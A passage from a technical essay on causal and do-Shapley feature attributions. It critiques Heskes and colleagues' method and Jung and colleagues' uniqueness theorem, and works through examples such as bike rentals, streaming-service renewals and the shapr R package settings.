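Marginal and conditional values do not change from column to column because neither depends on the causal structure. Conditional values assign 2 to $X_1$ even in the fork, where cooling the town would not change the season. Asymmetric conditional values are correct for the fork, but they cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from a cycle, since neither structure puts one feature before the other. Causal values distinguish them if the analyst has chosen the right column. An analyst who assumes a chain when the features share a hidden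 cause will attribute a third of the prediction to $X_1$, which does not affect it.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026), a paper on estimating feature importance without access to the model, groups causal values with conditional ones as attempts to stay true to the data rather than to the model. That label fits causal values poorly because, as the table shows, they change from column to column while the data stay the same.

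The entry for the cycle needs extra assumptions. The causal graphs introduced earlier contain no loops, so Heskes and colleagues use an extension of Pearl's rules and treat the data as the equilibrium of a process in which the features keep influencing each other. They also assume that setting $X_1$ to a value changes the expected $X_2$ by the same amount as observing that value. Some feedback loops violate this last assumption. Suppose each variable equals half of the other plus independent noise, and the two noise terms have equal variance. Then observing $X_1$ one unit higher raises the expected $X_2$ by 0.8, but setting it one unit higher raises the expected $X_2$ by only 0.5. The correct causal values for that loop would lie between the (0, 6) and (2, 4) patterns.

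### What people count as normal

The argument for preferring the causal row again rests on norm theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. In the chain above, a temperature of 3 adds 2 units to the prediction compared with the seasonal norm and 6 compared with the yearly average. The causal value of 4 is the mean of the two.

Conditional values give temperature the same 4 in the chain, so norm theory alone is not an argument against them. The objection to them is causal rather than psychological, because they credit $X_1$ even in structures where changing it would not change the model's output.

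Psychological research also doesn't settle whether to average over both orders. Heskes and colleagues cite a theory that people judge causation by considering several possible scenarios, which they take to favour averaging. They also cite work suggesting that people mostly blame or credit the root cause when events happen in sequence, which would favour the asymmetric answer of (4, 2). They conclude that the choice may depend on the context. One of their reviewers asked why imagining alternative scenarios should correspond to averaging over orders of features, and the published paper doesn't offer much of an answer.

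Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, turn norm theory into a formal requirement. If a feature affects the outcome identically in two models and its effect is positive, it should get a larger attribution in the model where its value is more unusual. They quote Kahneman and Miller's remark that a cause "must be an event that could easily have been otherwise". They also require that a feature get zero attribution if, given everything observed about the case, changing it could not have changed the outcome.

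Shapley values computed with $do$ can fail this second requirement, as Lee and colleagues show with photographs of faces. They used a classifier that predicts whether a person's mouth is open and asked how much the person's smile contributed. They trained one version on data reweighted to make smiling and an open mouth independent, to keep it from relying on the smile. In one photograph, a man is smiling with his mouth closed. Smiling can make people open their mouths but not close them, so the smile cannot have affected whether his mouth was open. The smile still received a positive $do$-based attribution, because setting "smiling" averages over everyone, including people whose mouths open when they smile.

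Lee and colleagues' alternative, counterfactual Shapley values, keeps what we can infer about this particular man from the photograph while changing the smile, and it gave an attribution indistinguishable from zero. This is an improvement, but questions about what would have happened in an individual case usually have no unique answer, even with experimental data. In another experiment, they could compute only upper and lower bounds.

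### Credit for a feature the model never reads

In the chain, causal values give $X_1$ a third of the credit, although $f=\beta x_2$ does not use it. As with age in the salary example, this can mislead anyone checking which inputs a program uses. If sex affects income and a lending program uses only income, an auditor could wrongly accuse the developer of using the applicant's sex as an input.

Causal Shapley values can also assign credit in ways that seem strange. In another of Sijben's examples, $X_3$ is 1 if either $X_1$ or $X_2$ is 1, and the model outputs $X_3$. When $X_1=0$ and the other two are 1, the output is 1, compared with an average of 3/4. The causal values are −1/12 for $X_1$ and 1/6 for each of the others. So $X_1$ appears to have lowered the output, even though the model doesn't use $X_1$ directly and the output is at its maximum.

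Causal Shapley values still satisfy Shapley's own axioms. Chen and colleagues recount that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed an additional axiom, Dummy, which requires a zero attribution for any feature whose value never changes $f$. Causal values violate this axiom. The name is confusing because Heskes and colleagues also use "dummy" for the null-player property, which causal values satisfy.

They answer the objection by saying that they set out to measure a feature's total effect on the prediction, including effects through other features. Sijben's thesis is likewise about how real-world features affect the output. For that purpose, a value of zero for season in the chain would be wrong. *Shapley Sets* (2023) reports the same argument from critics of marginal values, who consider leaving out an upstream cause especially misleading when people use the attributions to decide what to change.

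Sijben defends the equal split between $X_1$ and its copy $X_2$ for a different reason, because the two features provide the same information about the output. But that reason would also justify crediting a feature that only shares a hidden cause with $X_1$. In a further example, such a feature provides the same information, and the causal values correctly give it zero, whereas $X_1$ gets credit because changing it changes the output.

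Splitting each feature's value into direct and indirect effects solves most of the auditor's problem. If the model doesn't read feature $i$, plugging in $x_i$ makes no difference, so $m=v(S)$ and the direct effect is zero in every order. An auditor who sees "direct 0, indirect 2" will not conclude that the model reads the feature. But a direct effect of zero in one case doesn't establish that the model doesn't read the feature. A feature it does read can also have a direct effect of zero, for instance when its value happens to be average, so the auditor needs to check several cases.

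Causal values may be the better tool for auditing indirect discrimination. They attribute part of the prediction to sex if sex affects it through income, but not if sex is only correlated with one of the program's inputs. However, if a group is linked to certain postcodes only through a shared history, the group's causal attribution is zero even when the program disadvantages the group by penalising those postcodes.

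The reply about total effects also has a weakness, because a causal Shapley value is usually not the total effect. In the chain, setting season to its value raises the expected prediction by 4, but season's attribution is 2. Setting temperature alone raises the expected prediction by 6. The two effects add up to 10, but the difference to be explained is only 6, so efficiency requires at least one attribution to be smaller than that feature's total effect.

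The reduction grows with longer chains. Suppose each of ten features copies the one before it, and the model uses only the last. Whichever feature comes first in an order determines the output and gets all the credit, so each receives a tenth of the total. The root cause gets only a tenth even though it completely controls the output, and it would get half if the analyst had recorded only the root cause and one other feature. The total effect, $v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$, is therefore a better guide than the Shapley value for choosing an intervention.

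Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that causal Shapley values give root causes too little credit. In their example, $X_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus another random number between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of the two features. When $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, they calculate causal Shapley values of 3/4 for $X_1$ and 5/4 for $X_2$. They consider this misleading because $X_2$ could not have reached 2 unless $X_1$ was 1, so part of $X_2$'s contribution comes from $X_1$. Their method assigns credit to the graph's arrows instead of the features, and gives 3/2 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$.

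Their calculation uses a starting prediction of 0. If it used the average prediction, which is 1, the causal values would be 1/4 and 3/4, so the imbalance would remain. Sun and colleagues call the problem "causal reversion", but setting $X_2$ never changes $X_1$, so no causal effect is reversed. The disagreement is about whether a feature should get credit for a value that it owes to its causes. Averaging over all orders gives the feature some of that credit, which will always be too much for those who want to credit the root cause.

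### Reviewers and users

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper by Heskes and colleagues in 2020 after what the meta-reviewer called an intensive discussion. Some reviewers were enthusiastic, but others found the paper extremely hard to follow. The meta-reviewer also criticised the terminology, noted regrets that the experiments were sketchy, and asked for complex cases in which the root cause should not get all the credit.

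The reviews ranged from "a truly great paper" to "a clear cut reject". The reviewer who called it great said they were not an expert in $do$-calculus or Shapley values. The reviewer who wanted to reject it pointed out that the only test used one dataset with seven features and one trained model. Another reviewer at first thought causal Shapley values were just marginal Shapley values renamed, because they thought it obvious that intervening on some inputs doesn't change the others. The authors' response cleared this up, but the reviewer still asked why one should intervene on the features in the coalition at all, when the original purpose was to simulate a model that lacks the other features.

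That question has an answer only if the user wants to know about the world as well as the program. Another reviewer made a similar point about the dispute with Janzing and colleagues, whose paper has a different scope.

Heskes and colleagues wrote that user studies should establish how well causal values meet practitioners' needs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in a user study, but they excluded causal values because these need strong causal assumptions and take too long to compute for systems that must respond within milliseconds. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each review, they saw a risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and decided whether the case was a risk.

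None of the eight kinds made decisions reliably more accurate, but some made people more confident. With conditional values, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times the odds with no explanation. The kind participants found clearest was a variant of marginal values that draws each missing feature independently of all the others. This counts slightly against the idea that people prefer explanations that respect the relations among features. It counts only slightly because conditional values reflect correlations rather than causes.

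The result on confidence matters more for causal values. Norm theory predicts which explanations people will find natural, but in this study people could become more confident in their decisions without making better ones. A test of causal values would therefore have to measure both whether users like the explanation and whether they correctly predict what happens when a feature changes.

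## Computing causal Shapley values from a partial causal order

Computing causal Shapley values requires knowing, for every coalition $S$, how the features outside $S$ are distributed after an intervention sets the features in $S$. A complete causal model would provide this, but Heskes and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect one from practitioners. Even with the full causal graph and unlimited data, hidden causes may make it impossible to work out an intervention's effect.

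Their method requires less from the user, who sorts the features into ordered blocks so that a feature may affect features in later blocks but not in earlier ones. For each block with more than one feature, the user also specifies whether the features are correlated because they share a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The rest of the required information comes from a training set. The user can run the model $f$ on any inputs, so there is no need to estimate how the real outcome comes about.

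### The formula for ordered blocks

If every block holds a single feature and no hidden variable affects two of them, the blocks form an ordinary causal graph. Write $pa(j)$ for the direct causes, or parents, of feature $j$. Then

$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))=\prod_{j\in\bar S}P(X_j\mid X_{pa(j)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(j)\cap S}).$$

The intervention sets the features in $S$, so they have no factors of their own, but their values enter the factors of the features they affect. In the salary example, setting education to the higher level leaves the factors $P(A)$ and $P(R\mid A, D=1)$. We draw an age from $P(A)$, then draw a rank from $P(R\mid A, D=1)$, the distribution of rank among employees of that age with higher education.

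A chain graph extends this to larger blocks, with arrows between blocks and undirected lines between the features inside a block. Write $\tau$ for a block and $pa(\tau)$ for its parents, which are all the features in earlier blocks if the user knows nothing more specific. Let $C$ be the set of blocks with a hidden common cause and $M$ the set of blocks with mutual influence. Theorem 1 of Heskes and colleagues is

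$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))=\prod_{\tau\in C}P(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},x_{pa(\tau)\cap S})\;\prod_{\tau\in M}P(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},x_{pa(\tau)\cap S},x_{\tau\cap S}).$$

Both products condition a block's free features on all of the block's parents, set or free. They differ only in the last term, $x_{\tau\cap S}$, the values of the features set in the same block. This term appears only for blocks with mutual influence, because under a hidden common cause, setting one feature does not affect the others in its block. The right-hand side contains no $do$, so an analyst can estimate it from observational data.

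The proof uses the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus. Rule 1 deletes an observation that adds no information about the quantity in question. Rule 2 replaces setting a variable with observing it, provided that the variable is associated with that quantity only through its own effects. Rule 3 deletes an intervention that doesn't affect the quantity. The steps are:

1. Write the distribution as a product over blocks, each conditional on all earlier blocks and on $do(x_S)$. Rule 1 reduces the earlier blocks to the parents.
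2. Rule 3 deletes interventions on later blocks, which cannot affect earlier ones, and on any earlier features that act only through the parents.
3. Rule 2 turns the interventions on the parents into observations. This requires that no hidden cause affects features in two different blocks.
4. Only the interventions inside the block itself remain. With a hidden common cause, rule 3 deletes them. With mutual influence, rule 2 turns them into observations.

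The four two-feature structures discussed earlier are possible inputs to this formula. The chain puts $X_1$ in a block before $X_2$, and the fork reverses the order. The hidden common cause and the cycle both put the two features in a single block, but the block has a different label in each case.

### Drawing the samples

The bike-rental study by Heskes and colleagues has seven features in three blocks:

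- the trend, which is the number of days since January 2011
- the season, as a cosine and a sine of the time of year
- the weather, as temperature, feeling temperature, wind speed and humidity.

The variables in the season block are assumed to share a hidden common cause, and those in the weather block are assumed to influence each other. The trend is alone in its block, so it needs no such assumption.

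Their algorithm estimates $v(S)$ by simulation:

1. Begin a new simulated case, and repeat the steps below for as many cases as the user wants.
2. Go through the blocks in causal order, so that the parents of each block already have values, either set or drawn.
3. In a block with a hidden common cause, draw each free feature given the parents. Ignore any features that $S$ fixes in the same block.
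4. In a block with mutual influence, draw the free features together, given the parents and the fixed features in the block. Heskes and colleagues suggest Gibbs sampling, which redraws one feature at a time given the current values of the others.
5. Put the drawn values together with $x_S$ and run the model on them.
6. Average the model's outputs over all simulated cases.

The analyst does this for each coalition and puts the averages into the Shapley formula. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen's guide to the R package shapr, shows the steps for the coalition that contains only the cosine. The program draws a trend from its usual distribution, then a sine given that trend, and then all four weather features given the trend, the cosine and the sine. Because of the season block's label, the cosine's value does not affect the sine drawn.

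Step 3 doesn't quite match the theorem. When a block has a hidden common cause, the published pseudocode draws the block's free features independently, while the theorem uses their joint distribution. The theorem is right, because setting one feature does not remove the correlation among the others. Suppose two free features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. The average output is 1/2 under the joint distribution but 1/4 with independent draws. The mistake would make no difference for a model that only adds up its features. The current code in Olsen, in *asymmetric_and_causal_Shapley.R*, follows the theorem. When it draws such features from the training data, it takes them from the same row.

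### Marginal and conditional values as special cases

If the user puts all features in one block, there are no parents and the formula has a single factor. If the features share a hidden common cause, that factor is $P(X_{\bar S})$, so the causal values equal the marginal ones. If they influence each other, it is $P(X_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$, so the causal values equal the conditional ones. A user who computes marginal values to explain the real effects of features is therefore assuming that no feature affects any other.

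A third corollary is that asymmetric causal values equal asymmetric conditional values if every block has mutual influence. Causes enter first, so a coalition never contains an effect without its causes. Observing the coalition therefore doesn't change the distribution of earlier features outside it, just as setting it wouldn't.

### The bike-rental study

The data are daily counts of bikes rented in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Rentals rose over the two years and varied strongly with the season. Heskes and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, for 100 rounds on a random 80 percent of the days and kept the rest for testing. In a later rerun, Olsen's model had a typical error of about 800 rentals on the 144 test days.

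To draw the features, Heskes and colleagues assumed that all seven follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ estimated from the training data. If the features in $B$ have the values $x_B$, those in $A$ are then normal with mean

$$\mu_A+\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}(x_B-\mu_B).$$

This makes sampling fast but allows only linear dependence between features. The XGBoost model itself can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

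Across the test days, marginal values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. Causal values attributed much more of the high summer rentals and low winter rentals to the season. Heskes and colleagues then compared the two days from the earlier 13-degree example, 10 October and 3 December 2012. (Olsen's code and Bucur's slides use 9 October instead.) The temperatures were 13 and 13.27 degrees, and the model predicted 6117 and 6241 rentals. Both the temperature and the prediction were low for October and high for December.

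Marginal values credited temperature and gave almost the same explanation for both days. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the cosine, which they treat as the root cause. Symmetric causal values credited both features and explained the two days differently, which Heskes and colleagues considered the most sensible result.

Their figure left out symmetric conditional values. When Olsen added them, they were "extremely similar" to the symmetric causal values. The causal assumptions therefore made almost no difference to the symmetric values on these two days, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer causal to conditional values.

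Heskes and colleagues give a derivation in their supplement that suggests why. In a chain where season affects temperature, with a linear model that has weight $\beta_1$ on season, the conditional attribution of season differs from the causal one by $-\tfrac12\beta_1\alpha_2(x_2-E[X_2])$. Here $x_2$ is the temperature and $\alpha_2$ is the change in the expected season variable per degree. The difference is small if the model makes little direct use of season. This is probably true of the bike model, because the marginal values for the cosine, which reflect only its direct effect, varied much less than the causal ones.

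The normal distribution also affects how much credit the season gets. In Olsen's code, the cosine and sine are functions of the trend, so fixing the trend fixes the season exactly. With the chosen causal order and an exact calculation, the cosine would add nothing whenever the trend was added before it, and the trend would get that credit instead. The normal distribution doesn't capture this because a cosine has almost no linear correlation with a steady trend over two full years. Consistent with this, in Olsen's comparison of estimation methods for asymmetric conditional values, the normal distribution produced trend values closer to zero, and more negative values for the cosine, than two tree-based methods did. The season's credit in the study is therefore partly a result of a poor approximation.

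In a second example, in the supplement, Heskes and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They put age, gender, education and a genetic risk factor in the first block, the protein amyloid beta in the second, and two other biological markers in the third. With the features only weakly related, marginal and causal values were quite similar. Asymmetric values put more emphasis on the genetic risk factor because they gave it all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta.

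### What the blocks and labels leave out

As in the earlier two-feature examples, the data cannot correct a wrong order or label. In the bike study, Heskes and colleagues chose mutual influence for the weather because they did not know how to represent its intricate relations. But feeling temperature results from temperature, wind and humidity. Under the mutual-influence label, setting the feeling temperature also changes the expected air temperature, even though how warm a day feels does not affect how warm the air is.

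Hidden causes that affect more than one block are a harder problem, because there may be no correct choice of input. In the earlier example with $\beta=2$, $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$, the expected $X_2$ is 0.5 higher for each additional unit of $X_1$ observed. If only 0.2 of this is an effect of $X_1$ and the rest comes from a hidden common cause, the correct causal values are (0.8, 5.2). But every choice of blocks and labels leads to one of the two causal answers in the earlier table, (2, 4) or (0, 6), so the user has to give $X_1$ either too much credit or none.

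Symmetric causal Shapley values are less sensitive to mistakes in the causal order than asymmetric ones. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the user wrongly puts $X_1$ before $X_2$, the symmetric values stay the same because the features are independent in the data, but the asymmetric values change to 0 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$.

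It is sensible to repeat the calculation with several plausible partial causal orders. Bucur mentions a study in which Banerjee and colleagues did this with three partial causal graphs to explain how socioeconomic conditions relate to the spread of COVID-19. If a feature's attribution changes a lot from one graph to another, it depends on the assumed causal structure.

Nobody knows the correct causal values for the bike data, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't test it. The quality score that shapr reports can't test it either, because it measures how close $v(S)$ comes to the model's actual prediction. In theory, the conditional value function has the best possible score whatever the causal structure. In Olsen's run, causal and conditional values scored about equally well, and marginal values scored worse.

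### Causal values in the shapr package

Heskes and colleagues adapted an early version of shapr to compute causal values, but their version could only use the normal distribution. According to the changelog by Norsk Regnesentral (2026), the Norwegian research institute that maintains shapr, version 1.0.0 added causal and asymmetric values to the package itself. Later releases fixed one bug in asymmetric causal sampling and two in the weights of asymmetric values. The current version, 1.1.0, came out in September 2026.

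The manual, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Explanation with Dependence-Aware Shapley Values*, describes three settings that select the kind of value:

| Kind of Shapley value | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` | `asymmetric` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional (default) | none | none | FALSE |
| Marginal | none | TRUE | FALSE |
| Causal | list of blocks | TRUE or FALSE for each block | FALSE |
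| Asymmetric conditional | list of blocks | none | TRUE |
| Asymmetric causal | list of blocks | TRUE or FALSE for each block | TRUE |

Setting `confounding` to TRUE assumes a hidden common cause, and setting it to FALSE assumes mutual influence rather than independence. If a user supplies an order but leaves `confounding` empty, it does not default to FALSE, and the user gets conditional values.

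Users no longer have to assume a normal distribution. They can draw features with methods based on decision trees, neural networks or the training rows, or with a method for purely categorical data. Two regression methods work only for conditional values. They predict the model's average output directly from the observed features, without drawing the missing ones, so they cannot follow the chain of sampling steps.

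The package can also compute a single value for a group of features, which helps when two features measure nearly the same thing. In the bike data, the causal values of temperature and feeling temperature each ranged from about −500 to 500. When Olsen treated the two as one feature, the range doubled. The comparison of the October and December days included temperature but not feeling temperature, so it probably understated how much warmth contributed.

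In Olsen's run with six groups of features and all 64 coalitions, causal values took 15.4 seconds and conditional values 4.8, although Heskes and colleagues write that causal values add no computational complexity to conditional ones. Much of the extra time arises because shapr handles each coalition separately and so refits most of the conditional distributions eight times. This refitting adds little time with the normal distribution but a lot with slower methods. Asymmetric causal values took 1.5 seconds because only 12 coalitions respect the causal order.

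According to its manual, shapr outputs one attribution per feature and does not split it into direct and indirect effects. An auditor who wants to know whether a feature with a nonzero attribution affects the prediction directly has to compute the split separately or run shapr again to get marginal Shapley values.

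## Do-Shapley values: explaining a real outcome

The shapr package can run a model on any combination of feature values it draws, but the video streaming company mentioned earlier has only its records. It can't replay a customer's year with a different discount to see whether the customer would still renew. Jung and colleagues developed do-Shapley values for real-world outcomes like this one, which analysts can't query as they would a model. These values divide up $E[Y\mid do(x)]$, the expected outcome if someone set every feature to its value in $x$, by using $v(S)=E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$ in the usual Shapley formula.

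### Bug reports, discounts and renewals

The streaming example comes from *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software's documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers, so they knew the true causes of renewal, and trained a model to predict renewal from eight features. SHAP ranked discounts, ad spending and reported bugs as the most important. Customers who reported more bugs seemed more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts seemed less likely.

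In the simulation, discounts help renewal a little, and neither reporting a bug nor ad spending has any effect on it. It would therefore be a mistake to read these patterns as advice to cut discounts or seek more bug reports. The bug and discount patterns come mainly from how much a customer needs the product, which isn't among the model's inputs. Customers who need it report more bugs and renew more often, while the sales staff give large discounts to customers who seem uninterested.

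A smaller version makes the attributions easy to compute. Suppose half of the customers need the product. Of these, 80 percent report bugs and 20 percent get a discount. Of the other half, 20 percent report bugs and 80 percent get a discount. The probability of renewal is 0.3, plus 0.4 if the customer needs the product and 0.1 if the customer has a discount, so the average is 0.55. Only 48 percent of customers with a discount renew, because few of them need the product. If the company gave everyone a discount, 60 percent would renew.

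The table shows the attributions for a customer who needs the product, got a discount and reported bugs.

| Features in the analysis | Value function | Need | Discount | Bug report | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, bug report | Conditional | – | −0.061 | 0.111 | 0.05 |
| Discount, bug report | With do | – | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| All three | Conditional | 0.188 | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.25 |
| All three | With do | 0.185 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.25 |

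Without a record of product need, conditional values reproduce the misleading pattern, making the discount look harmful and the bug report look helpful. Do-Shapley values give both features the correct sign. Jung and colleagues include product need among the features, as in the last two rows. Even then, conditional values give the bug report almost seven times as much credit as the discount.

The do-Shapley value of the discount also depends on which features share the credit. Jung and colleagues let the analyst choose them, for example to leave out indirect causes. Omitted features still have effects, so the graph has to keep their influence. If an omitted feature passes an effect from one remaining variable to another, an arrow replaces it. If it causes two remaining variables, a two-headed arrow between them marks a hidden common cause. Omitting need therefore puts a two-headed arrow between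 discount and renewal. The 0.05 in the second row is still well defined, but the company couldn't calculate it from this graph and its records alone.

Witter and colleagues suggest stating such values in plain words, such as that a high family income raised a student's chance of admission by 10 percent. In that style, the discount raised this customer's chance of renewal by 6.5 points. However, no single action has that effect, because 6.5 is the average of two different effects. Giving everyone a discount would raise the renewal rate by 5 points, and giving one to everyone who needs the product would raise the rate in that group by 8 points. Giving a discount to a customer who would otherwise have none adds 10 points.

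### What the analyst supplies and what gets explained

Jung and colleagues assume that the analyst has data on the features and the outcome $Y$, and a causal graph that contains all of them and may also include hidden common causes. The features must be discrete, like the number of sales calls, and the outcome must be bounded. $Y$ comes last in the causal order, so it causes none of the features. This rules out explaining a disease by its symptoms. The equation that determines $Y$ can take any form.

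This is more than Heskes and colleagues require, but the graph can show hidden causes that no choice of blocks and labels could represent.

To simplify the formulas, Jung and colleagues subtract the average from $Y$, so that $E[Y]=0$ and the attributions add up to $E[Y\mid do(x)]$. On the original scale they add up to $E[Y\mid do(x)]-E[Y]$. This sum can be far from the observed difference between people with these feature values and the average. In the small example, customers who have a discount and have reported no bugs renew only 42 percent of the time, 13 points below average, because hardly any of them need the product. If need is not among the features, their do-Shapley values still add up to +5 points, all from the discount.

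The values also don't explain why one particular customer renewed, as Parafita and colleagues point out. $E[Y\mid do(x)]$ is an average over everything the features don't determine, so a single outcome $y$ will usually differ from it. Suppose a rural district with storks, as in the earlier example, has 15 births per thousand inhabitants where the average is 12. The values attribute 2 of the 3 extra births to being rural and none to the storks, which leaves 1 unexplained. Parafita and colleagues prove that noise can be treated as an additional player if it is added to $Y$ and no hidden cause links $Y$ to the features. The noise is then attributed exactly the remainder, here 1, and the other attributions stay the same. Renewal doesn't meet this condition because a customer either renews or doesn't, and the noise that turns a probability of 0.6 into a yes or a no can't be independent of the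 features that determine the 0.6.

### When the outcome is a model's output

If $Y$ is itself the output of a known function, $Y=f(X)$, then substituting $f(X)$ for $Y$ gives

$$v(S)=E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)],$$

which is the value function of Heskes and colleagues. Jung and colleagues therefore describe their proposal as a generalization of causal Shapley values, and Witter and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms.

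Even if a model predicts $Y$ well, its causal Shapley values can differ from the do-Shapley values of $Y$. With storks as the only feature, their do-Shapley value for a district's births is 0, but their causal Shapley value for the best possible prediction of those births is 1.2. Martin and Haufe also find that the two definitions differ only in whether they use $Y$ or $f$, and that this can change the attributions fundamentally.

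An analyst can still use do-Shapley values to explain a model by replacing $Y$ in the graph with the model's output, as Parafita and colleagues do. The output has an arrow from each of the model's inputs and no noise of its own. It automatically comes last in the causal order because no feature depends on it. Causes of the inputs stay in the graph even if the model doesn't use them directly, so they can receive credit, as season did in the bike-rental chain.

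### Four requirements for a causal contribution

Jung and colleagues list four properties that attributions $\phi_i$ should have. With the average outcome at zero, these are:

- Perfect assignment: the attributions add up to $E[Y\mid do(x)]$.
- Causal irrelevance: a feature gets zero if setting it to its value never changes the distribution of $Y$, whichever of the other features someone has already set.
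- Causal symmetry: two features get equal attributions if setting one always leads to the same distribution of $Y$ as setting the other, whichever of the remaining features someone has already set.
- Causal approximation: for every coalition, the attributions of its members add up to roughly the effect of setting them together. More precisely, the attributions minimise $\sum_S \omega(S)\,\bigl[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\bigr]^2$ for some positive and bounded weights $\omega(S)$.

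The first three are efficiency, null player and symmetry, restated in terms of interventions. Causal approximation takes the place of linearity.

Irrelevance and symmetry concern the specific feature values in the case being explained. Suppose that switching on $X_1$ always switches on $X_2$, and that only $X_2$ directly affects the outcome. When both are on, setting either one to on has the same effect, so they get the same attribution. Intrinsic causal contribution, an alternative measure, would give them different values. When both are off, their attributions may differ, because switching off $X_1$ need not switch off $X_2$.

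### A conflict between two of the requirements

As printed, causal approximation is incompatible with perfect assignment. With two features, the attributions minimise

$$\omega_1[v(1)-\phi_1]^2+\omega_2[v(2)-\phi_2]^2+\omega_{12}[v(1,2)-\phi_1-\phi_2]^2.$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\phi_1$ is zero, which means that

$$\omega_1[v(1)-\phi_1]+\omega_{12}[v(1,2)-\phi_1-\phi_2]=0.$$

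Perfect assignment makes the second bracket zero, so $\phi_1=v(1)$. In the same way, $\phi_2=v(2)$. The attributions can then add up to $v(1,2)$ only if $v(1,2)=v(1)+v(2)$. This doesn't hold in the chain from season to temperature to rentals, where $v(1)=4$ and both $v(2)$ and $v(1,2)$ are 6. With equal weights, the minimum is at 2.67 for season and 4.67 for temperature, which add up to 7.33 instead of 6. Adding features doesn't remove the conflict, which also arises whenever the expected outcome changes only after someone has set all of them.

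The results that the proof cites avoid the problem by constraining the attributions to add up to $v(N)$. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) describes the version that Charnes and colleagues solved in 1988, which minimises the same kind of weighted sum under this constraint. In the chain this gives 2 and 4, the Shapley values. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) proves the general result with the same constraint. Lundberg and Lee, whose theorem Jung and colleagues also cite, enforce the sum by giving the full coalition infinite weight, but the printed requirement that the weights be bounded rules this out.

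For $n$ features, the weight that leads to the Shapley value is proportional to $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$ for a coalition of size $s$. (Faigle and Grabisch print this the wrong way up, which makes a difference only with four or more features.) The weights also have to be the same for every outcome. With two features, the constrained solution is

$$\phi_1=v(1)+\frac{\omega_2}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\,[v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)],$$

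so an analyst who could choose new weights for each case could move credit between the features at will.

### Why only one measure qualifies

With the constraint added and the weights fixed, the proof by Jung and colleagues goes through. They first check that do-Shapley values have all four properties, and then show that nothing else does:

1. Attributions that solve a constrained least-squares problem of this kind are linear in $v$. So $\phi_i=\sum_S a^i_S\,v(S)$, with coefficients that don't depend on the outcome. It is therefore enough to find the coefficients from a few convenient outcomes.
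2. For any set of features $T$, take an outcome for which $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$, and 0 otherwise. To construct one, let every feature be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the rest, and let $Y$ be the product of the features in $T$. Setting all of $T$ to 1 makes $Y$ equal to 1. If even one of them remains free, $Y$ averages zero.
3. A feature outside $T$ has no effect on this outcome, so causal irrelevance gives it zero. Applying this to one set after another, from the largest down, shows that the coefficients come in pairs with opposite signs. Each $\phi_i$ is thus a weighted sum of the differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$.
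4. By causal symmetry, the weight of each difference depends only on the size of $S$.
5. Perfect assignment leaves the Shapley weights as the only possibility.

With two features, the formula after step 3 is $\phi_1=a\,v(1)+b\,[v(1,2)-v(2)]$. If $T$ contains both features, symmetry and perfect assignment give each of them 1/2, so $b=1/2$. If $T$ contains only the first feature, irrelevance gives the second 0, and the first gets 1. Then $a+b=1$, so $a=1/2$.

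The causal approximation requirement itself contains $E[Y\mid do(x_S)]$, so Jung and colleagues overstate their case when they call the theorem significant because its requirements don't restrict the value function to a fixed form. The features in step 2 are independent, and for independent features without hidden causes, observing a value and setting it are equivalent. The same proof therefore singles out conditional Shapley values if one replaces setting with observing in all four requirements. The theorem gives someone who prefers conditional Shapley values no reason to switch, and Sundararajan and Najmi made a similar complaint about uniqueness results in general. A better reason for the streaming company to choose do-Shapley values is that it wants to know what its own actions would change.

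### What a zero means

Parafita and colleagues prove that a feature's do-Shapley value is zero if the graph has no directed path from that feature to $Y$. Ad spending and bug reports have no such path in the simulation by Dillon and colleagues. A company that draws no path from ad spending to renewal will get zero for ad spending whatever its records contain, so it can't cite that zero as evidence that the ads don't work.

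A feature can have a do-Shapley value of zero and still affect the outcome, even if the graph is right. Suppose that a randomly chosen half of the customers get a discount, and a separately chosen random half get a sales call. The table shows renewal rates in percentage points above or below the average.

| | No call | Call |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | −3 | +1 |
| Discount | +3 | −1 |

For a customer who got both, setting the discount alone gives the average of +3 and −1, so $v(1)=1$. Setting the call alone gives $v(2)=0$, and setting both gives $v(1,2)=-1$. The discount's attribution is

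$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(-1-0)=0,$$

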